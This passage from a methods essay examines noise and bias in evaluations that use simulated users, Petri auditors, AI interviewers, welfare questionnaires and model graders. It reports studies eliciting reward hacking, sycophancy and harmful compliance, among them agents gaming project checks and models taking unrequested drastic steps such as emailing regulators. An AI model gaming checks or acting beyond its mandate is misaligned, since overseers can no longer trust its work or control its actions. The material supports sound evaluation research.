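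Lin and colleagues report substantial distances across models and experiments, although GPT-OSS-20B and the small Gemma 3 4B showed little drift in the film experiment. They suggest that more capable models drift more because they are better at inferring a person from context. That fits the film results, but Gemma 3 4B drifted the most in the border-security experiment.

A distance is hard to interpret on its own because, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, sampling noise pushes it above zero. For a yes-or-no trait with even odds, 30 trials per condition produce an average distance of about 0.10 even without drift. With the five trials per condition they could afford for Gemini 3 Flash, the average is about 0.25. Shuffling the condition labels and recalculating would show how much of each distance is noise.

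Some of the controls are also doubtful. A statement about border security cannot change a person's race, but it might well change their answer to another control question, how urgent they consider terrorism. A difference in answers about terrorism could therefore be an ordinary reaction that real people would also have.

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose specifying the persona in more detail. After the conversation, they ask the simulated user a further question, such as "How many books do you read in a year?" They pick one answer at random from all those given under both conditions, add it to the persona and run both conditions again, so that both simulated users start with the same reading habits. They repeat this with more questions until the distance is small enough.

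Drift usually fell, but not for every model. In the border-security experiment, adding general details such as income, education and marital status sometimes increased drift at first, while questions closely related to the topic worked better. The measured effects of the conditions changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted the original estimates.

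Both results have other possible explanations. A detailed persona makes a model's answers more predictable, which alone lowers the distance. If 95% of the answers to a yes-or-no question are the same, the noise in 30 trials produces a distance of about 0.04 instead of 0.10. Added details can also change which people the study represents, so the measured effect may move even if the two conditions were comparable from the start. Lin and colleagues warn that describing a trait in a prompt is not the same as holding it constant statistically.

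The test takes little enough work for almost any study with simulated users to include it. In the sycophancy study, the condition is the target model. The researcher could ask each simulated user at the end, in a separate branch, about its education or its experience with money. If users who talked to model A claim more financial training than users who talked to model B, the two models were not tested on comparable users.

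### Checking the simulated user

Several published suites score how good a simulated user is. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested such suites in November 2026 by planting faults. They took real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things like games and web apps, and had a simulated user replay each one with a new agent. They then repeated the replays with one of ten faults added, such as the simulated user pursuing a different goal, approving broken work or stopping too early.

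SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the faults, and VISTA detected five. All three suites missed favouritism, in which the simulated user had instructions to excuse one agent's errors, accept its imperfect work and give it warmer feedback. This bias is especially damaging in a study that compares agents. It is also hard to spot in a single transcript because some real users are forgiving, and it appears only when someone compares how the same user treats different agents.

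Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose a suite that checks whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as a trusted reference, behave like real users as a group, and individually keep to the goals, requirements and manner of the people they represent. The suite detected all ten faults in its test, though its developers had chosen them.

The count makes its advantage on favouritism look larger than it is. The fault lowered the suite's measure of ranking agreement by 0.04 and SimulatorArena's by 0.03. The 95% interval excluded zero for the suite and just reached it for SimulatorArena. The new measure separated biased from unbiased sets of conversations almost perfectly when all the favoured agent's conversations were biased, with an AUROC of 0.99 against 0.64 for the best existing measure, but it scored only 0.55, hardly better than guessing, when a tenth were biased.

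The ranking check also needs a reference. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues built theirs from about 1,000 real sessions per agent, and a researcher with that much evidence about an agent needs a simulated user less. The check is most useful for testing a simulated user on well-known agents before using it on new ones. It would miss a simulated user's preference for a new agent that is not in the reference.

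A simpler check is whether the simulated user follows its instructions. Jain and Sandhu had a model write several criteria for each task and grade every conversation against them. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated user had violated at least one criterion, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. This hardly changed the agent's success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. A test of whether an agent looks up a customer's identity before acting could therefore be badly distorted even if the overall score looked normal.

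### When simulated users are good enough

Zhou, Sun and colleagues still defend simulated users for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons of models. A researcher can send the same instructions to every target as often as necessary, which would be impractical with people. Simulated users are also cheap. One of the more faithful ones in Jain and Sandhu's tests cost about 2 cents per conversation, so simulating the user for ten runs of the fifty sycophancy scenarios with both targets would cost less than $20.

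A comparison averaged over many conversations is fair if the simulated user's faults affect both targets equally. For example, an overly polite simulated customer that adds 10 points to every agent's score leaves the gaps between agents unchanged. Equal effects are most plausible for two versions of the same model that write similarly, since the simulated user has fewer differences to react to. They are less plausible when the targets have different styles, or when the simulated user is from the same model family as one of the targets.

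Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared simulated users' rankings of nine agents with a ranking based on real users' reactions. The best simulated user agreed with real users on 30 of the 36 pairs of agents, and one that behaved more realistically in other respects agreed on 26. Guessing would get about 18 right. This is accurate enough to identify agents that are clearly better or worse, but simulated users could still rank similar agents in the wrong order. Testing each agent with several simulated users would show whether a gap between agents depends on one simulated user, though they may all share the same cooperative habits.

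The defence does not extend to absolute rates. A target that gives way to a simulated user in 5% of conversations may have a different rate with real users, who may be more stubborn or leave sooner. For claims about real users, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, covering each domain and both easy and hard cases, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. With 50 human conversations per target, the standard error of the gap between two targets can be as high as 10 percentage points, so this check could show that a simulated user had reversed a large difference but could not confirm a small one.

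## Interviewers and automated auditors

Unlike a simulated user, which plays a part in a test somebody else designed, an interviewer or auditor designs the test as it goes along, deciding what to ask, what to follow up and when to stop. Two runs with the same instructions can therefore give the target model tests of different difficulty. The scores would then differ even if the target behaved consistently and the grader made no mistakes.

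### Interviewer effects in human surveys

Survey researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. Interviewers differ in how they phrase a follow-up and how readily they accept a refusal, so people who talk to the same interviewer tend to give similar answers.

Rashidi (2026), in *Effects of interviewers on response to income and wealth items*, measured an interviewer effect in SHARE, a European survey of people aged about 50 and over. Before the 2015 interviews, interviewers predicted what share of their respondents would reveal their income. Among 41,934 respondents in 12 countries, those whose interviewer was more optimistic than the national median were generally more likely to answer questions about money. In Italy, the difference in response rates for bank balances was 26 percentage points in the complete records and 21 points when Rashidi filled in missing data statistically.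 In Sweden, it was 2 to 4 points, which could be due to chance.

This does not prove that optimism makes respondents more likely to answer, because nobody assigned interviewers to respondents at random, and an interviewer who works in a district where people are forthcoming may rightly expect more cooperation. Rashidi also warns that the standard errors are probably too small, because the analysis treats people with the same interviewer as independent. Each interviewer saw about 36 respondents on average, so by the design effect formula an intraclass correlation of only 0.02 would inflate the variance of a mean by 70%.

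SHARE had 1,172 interviewers, whose habits partly average out, but a study of language models often uses one auditor with one set of instructions. If that auditor gives up too easily, it does so in every conversation, and running more conversations will not reveal the problem.

### How a Petri audit works

Petri is an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 and later handed to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. An audit begins with a scenario instruction, usually a paragraph long. Meridian Labs' documentation for the tool, *Inspect Petri*, includes an example about sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode. The auditor uses the instruction to invent the user, write the system prompt (the target's standing instructions) and conduct a conversation of up to 30 turns. A grader then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on as many as 38 dimensions, such as sycophancy and awareness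 of being tested.

| Step | What can differ between two runs |
|---|---|
| Scenario instruction | Nothing, unless the researcher edits it |
| Set-up | The user, system prompt and tools that the auditor invents |
| Conversation | The auditor's messages and the target's replies |
| Simulated tools | The files, emails or search results that the auditor makes up when the target uses a tool |
| Rollback | Whether the auditor goes back and tries again, from where, and how often |
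| Grading | The score on each dimension |

The simulated tools give the auditor more influence than a simulated user usually has. If the target opens the accounts to check for fraud, the auditor invents their contents on the spot, including how damning they are, so one run may contain a signed confession and another an ambiguous spreadsheet.

Rollback, which is on by default, lets the auditor return to an earlier point and try a different approach when the target resists, so the audit becomes a search. Suppose one target misbehaves in 5% of attempts and another in 20%. If the auditor may try five times and the grader scores the worst attempt, the rates become 23% and 67%, and a fourfold difference shrinks to a threefold one. The more resistant target also faces more attempts, because the auditor has no reason to go back once it has succeeded.

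Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) switched rollback off in most of the experiments in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* to simplify measurement, so each audit had only one branch. When they switched it back on and raised the limit from 30 turns to 235, the most concerning branch of each audit scored higher than an ordinary single-branch audit for all three targets they tested. Some of that increase may come from the grader's false alarms.

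Laboratories rely on these audits when they release models. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. In the first published results, which covered 14 models and 111 scenario instructions, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the lowest-risk frontier model, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional", and a different auditor could easily reverse such a small lead.

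For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 scenario instructions once with every target. Three graders scored the resulting 362 transcripts per target, which gave 1,086 scores. That total can make the sample look larger than it is, since the scores come from 362 conversations about 181 situations. No auditor repeated a scenario with the same target, so readers cannot tell whether a high score on one scenario reflects a lasting weakness or an unlucky conversation. Anthropic also says that the scores are mainly meaningful relative to each other, because their absolute level depends on how many scenarios could bring out a given behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary.

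### What happens when the auditor knows more

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested how much a Petri result depends on what the auditor has read. They used two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which makes four pairs. Every target played a coding agent. The auditors tried to elicit three behaviours:

- harmful compliance, meaning that the agent builds something harmful because the request looks like part of a legitimate task
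- reward hacking, meaning that the agent makes a project's checks report success without doing the work
- sycophancy, meaning that the agent endorses a defective code change under pressure

Slater and colleagues kept the scenario instruction for each behaviour the same and varied only the extra material available to the auditor. In the first condition, it had none. In the second, it could browse a real open-source codebase for inspiration, which earlier research had found makes audits more realistic. In the third, it could read transcripts of the target taking a published benchmark on a similar behaviour, along with the abstract of the benchmark's paper. The researchers ran each combination of pair, behaviour and condition 20 times and averaged the scores of three graders.

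The extra material had a large effect on reward hacking, and the two kinds worked in opposite directions. These are the mean scores on the scale from 1 to 10:

| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
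| Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Slater and colleagues summarise the effects as *odds ratios*, the factors by which each kind of material multiplies the odds of scoring above any given level. The ratio was 0.28 for the codebase and 24.7 for the transcripts. If 20% of runs scored above 5 without extra material, about 6.5% would do so with the codebase and 86% with the transcripts.

The transcripts raised every pair's mean by 3 to 4 points. Under the same auditor and condition, the two targets never differed by more than about 2 points. If an auditor with transcripts scored one target and an auditor without them scored the other, the difference in scores would mostly reflect the difference between the auditors.

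A follow-up experiment suggests why the transcripts had this effect. Slater and colleagues gave the auditors only the benchmark's abstract, and most of the increase remained. The abstract explains how to create impossible tasks by making the written specification conflict with the tests, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. An auditor that has read it can build such tasks, so the target faces a harder audit. Information about this target's past behavior seems to have added little.

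The codebase may have reduced reward hacking by tying the auditor to a setting that was poor for eliciting it, or by making the situation look real to the targets. The graders' realism ratings rose by more than a point in the two pairs with Grok as auditor, the same pairs in which reward hacking fell, but that fits both explanations. The two pairs with GPT-5.6 as auditor already had reward hacking scores near the bottom of the scale, so those scores had little room to fall.

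For the other two behaviours, neither kind of material had a consistent effect across pairs. In the sycophancy test with GPT-5.6 as auditor, adding the codebase lowered DeepSeek's score from 5.7 to 4.1 and raised Grok's from 3.4 to 5.0. Without the codebase, DeepSeek looked clearly more sycophantic than Grok, by about 3.6 standard errors. With it, Grok scored slightly higher, though that difference could be chance. A laboratory that gave its auditor the codebase for realism would not have found DeepSeek more sycophantic.

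The harmful compliance results cover only the pairs with Grok as auditor. OpenAI's safeguards flagged GPT-5.6's requests as a possible cybersecurity risk and blocked them, except when the auditor had the codebase. If Slater and colleagues had kept the remaining GPT-5.6 runs, they would have had GPT-5.6 data only for the condition with codebase access.

The codebase effect also carried over to other scenarios better than the transcript effect did. Slater and colleagues ran five reward-hacking scenario instructions from earlier research at Anthropic, each four times per pair and condition. A library of codebases lowered the scores in three of the four pairs, but the transcripts no longer raised them. When graders applied the earlier study's yes-or-no question to the same audits, both effects were in their original directions, but neither was statistically significant.

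Ahlqvist and colleagues similarly found that results depended on the auditor's style. Before each auditor action, a copy of the target model criticised several drafts and chose the one that looked most like real use. The resulting audits were longer, subtler and more gradual for every target. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. In the ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's bad behaviour involved drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, which the subtler audits no longer provoked. The Claude models more often went along with harm hidden in routine work.

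The method also makes the instrument differ between targets, because each target critiques its own audit. GPT-5.5 took the scenario's purpose into account in about 9% of its critiques, compared with about 49% for Opus 4.8, so GPT-5.5's audits drifted further from their instructions. In a small test, replacing GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 as the critic brought the audits back in line with their instructions.

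### What the twenty runs show about noise

The differences between conditions in Slater and colleagues' study come from the auditor's configuration and would persist with a thousand runs per cell. Run-to-run noise appears in the spread among the 20 runs within a cell, which differ only in their random draws.

That spread was large in the middle of the scale. When Grok audited Grok for reward hacking without extra material, the 95% interval for the mean ran from 3.65 to 5.90, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.6 points between runs. Two runs of this audit would typically differ by several points even if nothing had changed. For harmful compliance with the same pair, the standard deviation was about 3.3. It fell to 0.9 for reward hacking with transcripts, where most scores were close to 10 and had little room to vary.

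With a standard deviation of 2.6, twenty runs per cell give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 2.3 points between two cells. The transcripts' effect was well above that. Detecting a one-point gap at the same 80% chance would take about 106 runs per cell, so the study could easily have missed modest effects on sycophancy in individual pairs.

The 2.6 points combine variation in the auditor's choices, the target's replies and the grading. Slater and colleagues did not regrade the same transcripts or replay the same auditor messages to the target, so nobody can tell from these data which source is largest. Averaging three graders' scores should have reduced the grading variation. The graders agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 to 0.75 depending on the behaviour.

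The tool was designed to return the same sample transcripts in every run when an auditor asked for them, so the selection could not add to the spread. This makes the comparison more precise, but the whole condition then depends on one random selection, and a different selection might have produced a somewhat different effect.

An auditor malfunction can also look like good behaviour by the model being tested. In one sycophancy run, the Grok auditor wrote its tool calls as plain text, so no audit took place, and the run received the lowest possible score. That failure lowered the cell's mean from about 7.7 to 7.4.

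### AI interviewers of people

Language models now interview people for market research and social science, and they introduce their own interviewer effects. A provider can also retire a model halfway through a study.

The interviewing model changed partway through the study in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), which tested whether an hour-long interview helps a language model predict how a person would resolve 25 moral dilemmas. DeepSeek-R1 interviewed the first 20 participants, recruited in October 2025, mostly through campus networks. By September 2026 DeepSeek had withdrawn R1 from its service, so DeepSeek-V4 interviewed the other 26, most of whom came from online media. If the second group's interviews had been more revealing, the reason could have been the new interviewer, the different people or the eleven months between the two rounds.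 Su and colleagues acknowledge this confound. R1's weights are public, so another host could have run it, although changing hosts can also change a model's output.

The main comparison avoids the problem because it is within the second group. The interviewer asked each of the 26 people three to five adaptive follow-up questions, based on what that person had said, and the same people also answered four fixed follow-ups. A model given the adaptive version predicted 40.2% of the dilemma answers correctly, against 39.4% with the fixed version. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.8 points in favour of fixed questions to 4.2 in favour of adaptive ones. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants was right 40.7% of the time, so the interviews may have contained too little relevant information for either kind of follow-up to help.

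The form of an interview also affects how much people say. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), spoken interviews produced about twice as many words per person as typed ones.

Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *InterviewPlayground*, asked whether simulated participants could replace people when researchers compare AI interviewers. They tested five interviewers on three topics: weight management, Asian American politics and the use of AI at work. Each interviewer spoke with 30 people per topic, for a total of 450 people. All five interviewers ran on the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, so they differed only in the instructions and software around it.

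Each simulated participant had a short persona, six traits such as talkativeness and willingness to disclose, and 200 invented memories. When the interviewer asked a question, the simulation retrieved the five most relevant memories, with some random error to imitate forgetting, and a language model wrote the answer. All five interviewers interviewed the same 30 simulated participants, whereas each interviewer in the human studies interviewed different people. Comparisons between interviewers in the human studies therefore include chance differences between groups of 30, which the simulation removes.

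Across 12 measures, the simulated and human results had an average correlation of 0.86. The correlation was weaker for participants' comfort (0.60) and overall experience (0.67). Each correlation is calculated from 15 points, one for each interviewer and topic, so even if the points were independent, a correlation of 0.60 would have a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.85. Some of the agreement may also reflect differences between topics, because people give long answers on topics they have a lot to say about, in both settings and whoever asks the questions. Ivey and colleagues set the mix of traits from surveys of the people in the human studies, which probably also increased the agreement.

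The simulation reproduced some failures closely. People and simulated participants both became annoyed when an interviewer repeated a question five or six times. But people who felt uncomfortable often didn't say so until after the interview, while simulated participants said so at once. That prompted the interviewer to change the subject, so it behaved more considerately in the simulation than with people.

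### Interviewing models about themselves

Researchers also ask models what they prefer and how they are doing, partly to learn whether models have *welfare*, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. The answers can have consequences. For example, Anthropic has committed to asking each model about its retirement beforehand and publishing the answers.

A questionnaire is easy to repeat, and the answers can look stable. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, adapted a 42-item wellbeing questionnaire designed for people and gave it 20 times to each of four models at temperature 0.7, with each item in a fresh conversation. On a scale from 42 to 294, Claude Opus 4 averaged 177.7 with a standard deviation of 4.8, so the mean has a standard error of about 1 point.

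The score was far less stable when the prompt changed in ways that should not matter. When Tagliabue and Dung asked for the reply inside a code block, Opus 4's average rose to 204.0, with a spread as small as before. That shift is more than five times the standard deviation between repeats. Differences between models changed too. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 32 points higher than Opus 4 on the original questionnaire, but the two models' averages were almost identical when the prompt asked for a mathematical symbol after every sentence.

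Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, compared five published or adapted methods of eliciting preferences. In the first, a model chooses between two outcomes, and in the second, it predicts its own choice. In the next two, the model can collect points for a growing penalty, described in numbers in one method and in words in the other, and the measure is when it stops. In the last, the model states how much of one outcome it would trade for another. Hung tested eight models on 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and loss of memory, running every outcome through each method five times.

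Hung then found that only 12.4% of the variance between models in their preferences among the outcomes was consistent across instruments, while the other 87.6% depended on the instrument used. In simulated data with no instrument effect, the instrument-dependent share stayed below 36.5% in 95% of cases. Hung's reliability coefficient was 0.348, where 1 means that a preference profile would be the same with any set of instruments. Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

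These figures also imply that spreading 25 answers across more instruments would increase reliability. It would be about 0.12 for 25 repeats through one instrument, 0.35 for five repeats through each of five instruments, and 0.57 for one question through each of 25 instruments.

However, the five instruments may not all measure the same thing. A model could prefer one outcome to another and still be bad at predicting its own choices, as people are. The analysis also leaves out three of the eight models, including Claude, because too many of their answers were unusable. Even so, low agreement among the instruments is a good reason not to report one instrument's result as the model's preference.

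A model could also give the same answer under every wording because it was trained to, whether or not the answer is true. Tagliabue and Dung found that many commercial models refused to discuss their own states in 80% to 100% of attempts. They point out that when a model has been rewarded for denying feelings, its denials are not evidence either way. The same holds for a model trained to say that it suffers.

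Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared models' reports with their internal activity. In each of eight small open models, they found directions in the activations that correspond to contrasts such as happy versus sad and bored versus interested. They checked these *probes* by pushing the activations along each direction and confirming that the model's writing changed accordingly. They then ran 100 ten-turn conversations per model and, after each turn, asked the model in a separate branch to rate its state from 0 to 9. They computed each rating as the average implied by the model's token probabilities, so sampling added no noise to it.

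The ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. Even among the models and states with a significant positive link, the probe reading from before the question explained only 2.0% of the variance in the ratings. The probe explained 13.6% when Martorell and Bianchi read it after the question, at the point where the answer begins. Asking a question shifted the probe reading by about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much. In 23 of 32 cases, the rating was more closely related to the probe for another state than to the probe for the state being rated.

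The probes are also imperfect measures. The models had at most 27 billion parameters, and larger ones might report better, although size made no difference within this range. Tagliabue and Dung tested stated preferences against behaviour by letting three Claude models choose which letters to read in a virtual building. A model equally interested in all four kinds of letter would have spent 25% of its reading on its stated favourite topics. The actual share was 42% for Opus 4, 55% for Sonnet 4 and 26% for Sonnet 3.7. Tagliabue and Dung remain unsure whether any of these tests measures welfare.

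*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) compares every pair of attributes a model might want to have, each in a fresh conversation, with the options in both orders and under several framings. This removes order effects and exposes sensitivity to wording, but it cannot show whether a consistent preference is more than a trained habit of speech.

### Adaptive questions or a fixed script

An adaptive auditor is most useful for finding out whether a model can behave badly. A single clear transcript is enough to show that it can, however unusual the path to it. The auditor can also find behavior that few people would have written a fixed test for. In its early Petri runs, Anthropic found that models given broad powers sometimes tried to report their employers for wrongdoing, even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

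A clean result from an adaptive auditor is much weaker evidence. In Slater and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 drew almost no reward hacking from Grok 4.5 at first, but the mean score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor had extra material to read. The target model was the same in both conditions, so the first score mainly showed that the auditor did not know where to look.

A fixed script helps in comparing models because every target gets the same words, as in Anthropic's Siren test. It works best in short tests, because by the third turn a scripted message may reply to something the target never said. A script also covers only the situations its writers thought of, so a comparison needs many scripts to avoid relying on one unusually easy or tempting scenario.

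Researchers can let an auditor explore and then turn its discoveries into fixed tests. After finding the whistleblowing behaviour, Anthropic varied one feature of the scenario at a time and found that the models' freedom to act, the leadership's complicity and the seriousness of the wrongdoing all affected how often the models reported it. This approach can bias a ranking of models. If the auditor explored only model A, the saved scenarios are ones in which A did badly, partly by chance, and model B will look better on them even if the two are equally safe. Exploring both models and discarding the original runs before the comparison avoids most of this bias.

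A less rigid option is to keep the auditor but leave it less to invent. For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic added concrete names, places and background to many scenario instructions because auditors had been filling gaps with implausible details. For a repeatable measure of one behaviour, Meridian Labs recommends Petri Bloom, which generates a set of tests for that behaviour and runs them with the same kind of auditor. The auditor still improvises its messages, so a fair comparison requires running both targets on the same scenarios and repeating each scenario several times.

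## Estimating how much each source contributes

Researchers can make an audit more precise by repeating each scenario, adding scenarios, or adding graders, but few have the resources to do all three. The best choice depends on how much of the variation in the scores comes from each source. These amounts are the study's *variance components*, and a researcher can estimate them from a small trial run.

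### Questions and answers

In the simplest case there are only two sources. Some questions are harder than others, and the model may answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with the *law of total variance*:

$$\operatorname{Var}(A) = \operatorname{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(A \mid x)\big]$$

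Here *A* is the score of one answer and *x* is the question. The first term, which Wang calls data noise, is the variance of the questions' long-run average scores. The second, prediction noise, is the variance in scores between answers to the same question, averaged over questions.

Suppose a target gives in to the user 10% of the time in half of the scenarios and 30% of the time in the other half. Both rates are 10 percentage points from the mean, so the variance between scenarios is 0.1², or 0.01. Within a scenario, a yes-or-no outcome has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 in the first half and 0.21 in the second, or 0.15 on average. The total variance is 0.16. Any yes-or-no score that averages 20% has this same total (0.2 × 0.8), regardless of how much of it is between scenarios and how much is within them.

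The division changes when a researcher compares two models on the same questions. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the difficulty that both models share, but the chance variation in their answers adds up. Wang analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang had about 1,000 answers per problem from each model. The standard error due to the choice of problems was typically less than half the standard error due to the answers.

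For two training runs of a coding agent that started from the same checkpoint, the standard deviation from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the standard deviation from sampling one answer per task. Averaging 36 answers per task would make the two equal and cut the standard error of the gap between the runs' scores to about a quarter of its single-answer value. Further averaging could not bring it below about a sixth of that value, because the noise from the choice of tasks would remain.

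The larger source also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, answers contributed more noise than questions at temperature 0.8 and less at 0.2, though the total was similar. All of Wang's data come from tests whose questions have correct answers, so they do not show whether answers also outweigh scenarios in a safety test with long conversations, or how much noise a simulated user or grader adds.

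### A term for each instrument

*Generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational and psychological tests, extends the same idea to any number of sources. It treats each score as a sum of effects:

$$Y = \mu + \alpha_i + \gamma_g + \rho_v + (\alpha\gamma)_{ig} + (\alpha\rho)_{iv} + (\gamma\rho)_{gv} + c + e$$

The overall average is μ. The effect of scenario *i* is $\alpha_i$, the severity of grader *g* is $\gamma_g$, and the effect of wording *v* of the grader's prompt is $\rho_v$. The terms in brackets are *interactions*, such as a grader being unusually strict about one scenario. The last two terms are the chance variation in one run of the conversation (*c*) and in one grader call (*e*).

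Each effect has its own variance component. If the effects are independent, the variance of the study's average is the sum of the components, each divided by the number of separate draws that the study makes from that source. For one target, one prompt wording and no interactions, this gives

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{grader}}}{n_g} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{conversation}}}{n_i n_c} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{call}}}{n_i n_c n_g}$$

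where $n_i$ is the number of scenarios, $n_c$ is the number of conversations per scenario, and $n_g$ is the number of graders, each of which reads every transcript once.

Suppose the variance components in the sycophancy study are 0.04 for scenarios, 0.0025 for graders, 0.09 for conversations and 0.01 for grader calls. They add up to about 0.14, the variance expected when the target gives way in about 17% of conversations. The square root of the grader component is 0.05, so the rates that different graders would report have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Two readings of one transcript by the same grader disagree 2% of the time, which is twice the grader-call component. Two conversations on the same scenario lead to different verdicts 20% of the time, about as often as in the persuasion test by Nogueira and colleagues.

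The table shows what each source adds to the squared standard error with 50 scenarios.

| Source | One of everything else | Three graders | Four conversations per scenario | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 0.00080 | 0.00080 | 0.00080 | 0.00080 |
| Graders | 0.00250 | 0.00083 | 0.00250 | 0.00083 |
| Conversations | 0.00180 | 0.00180 | 0.00045 | 0.00045 |
| Grader calls | 0.00020 | 0.00007 | 0.00005 | 0.00002 |
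| Total | 0.00530 | 0.00350 | 0.00380 | 0.00210 |
| **Standard error** | **0.073** | **0.059** | **0.062** | **0.046** |

The conversation component is 36 times the grader component, but in the simplest design the grader contributes more to the error. This is because random variation partly averages out across the study's 50 conversations, while there is only one grader. Adding two graders therefore reduces the error more than adding three conversations per scenario. It also takes only 100 extra grader calls, instead of 150 extra conversations that also need grading.

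With a single grader, two hundred scenarios with one conversation each bring the standard error down to 0.057. Adding more scenarios cannot bring it below 0.05, because the grader alone contributes that much.

A researcher with one grader would not notice this limit. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the 50 scores by the square root of 50, which gives a standard error of 0.053. That figure omits the variation between graders, because the same grader's severity affects every score. A nominal 95% interval based on this standard error would contain the average over all such graders only about 85% of the time. With 500 scenarios, the interval would be much narrower and would contain that average only about 47% of the time.

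On real data, Messing found that nominal 95% intervals of this simple kind contained the true value 80% of the time on a safety test, and only 49% of the time when graders rated political ideology on a numerical scale. If the errors were roughly normal, 49% means that the real standard error was about three times the one used to calculate the intervals, so the intervals left out about eight times as much variance as they included.

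### Random and fixed effects

The standard error should include the grader term only if the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about more than one grader. Statisticians call an effect *random* if the levels in the study stand for a larger population, and *fixed* if the conclusion applies only to those levels. If the claim is "this grader would mark about 17% of such conversations as sycophantic," the grader is fixed and the standard error is 0.053. The broader claim that "the target gives way in about 17% of such conversations" needs the grader term, which raises the standard error to 0.073 on the same evidence.

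*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats both its writing tasks and its seven AI graders as random, on the grounds that they represent the tasks and graders that could have been used. This is easier to defend for tasks than for graders, because nobody draws language models at random from a list, so the larger population of graders is partly hypothetical. Messing treats test items and prompt wordings as random but temperature as fixed, because temperature is a setting the researcher chooses.

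The same decision applies to the questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and published as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two measures. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the specific questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on all similar questions.

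In the sycophancy study, the standard error for a claim about these 50 scenarios alone leaves out the scenario term. This makes little difference with one grader and one conversation per scenario, where the standard error falls from 0.073 to 0.067. With three graders and four conversations per scenario, it falls from 0.046 to 0.036. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

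Developers who rerun a test and report only the spread between runs are measuring the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. Wang argues that they rarely want this, because most tests are meant to measure an ability that extends beyond their particular questions. Safety tests usually have the same aim. A developer who learns that a model flatters users in 17% of 50 invented scenarios wants to know how often it will flatter real users.

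### Getting the components from a pilot

A pilot must vary a source to show its variance component. A pilot with one conversation and one verdict per scenario shows only a combined variance of about 0.14 for scenarios, conversations and grader calls. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the same reason for repeating trials in any test. With a single attempt per question, nobody can tell whether a model is unusually good at that question or made a lucky guess.

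Suppose the pilot has 30 scenarios with four conversations each, and three graders read every transcript twice. That takes 120 conversations and 720 grader calls. The researcher works upwards from the smallest unit, doing the first three steps separately for each grader and averaging the results:

1. The variance between two readings of the same transcript, averaged over all transcripts, estimates the call component. In the example it is about 0.01.
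2. The researcher averages the two readings of each transcript and calculates the variance of these averages among conversations on the same scenario. It comes to about 0.095. Half of the call component, 0.005, is still in there, and subtracting it leaves 0.09 for conversations.
3. The average for each scenario rests on four conversations and eight readings. The variance between these averages is about 0.064, of which 0.09/4 + 0.01/8, or about 0.024, is left over from conversations and calls. Subtracting it leaves 0.04 for scenarios.
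4. The graders read the same transcripts, so differences between their overall rates come from severity and a very small amount of call noise. Their variance is about 0.0025.

The calculation gives these values on average. In a real pilot each estimate has error, and a subtraction can produce a negative variance, which researchers usually set to zero. Most researchers use software that estimates all the components at once by *restricted maximum likelihood*, which also handles missing scores. They then put the estimates into the formula for the standard error to compare different designs, as in the table above. In generalizability theory, this second stage is called a *decision study*.

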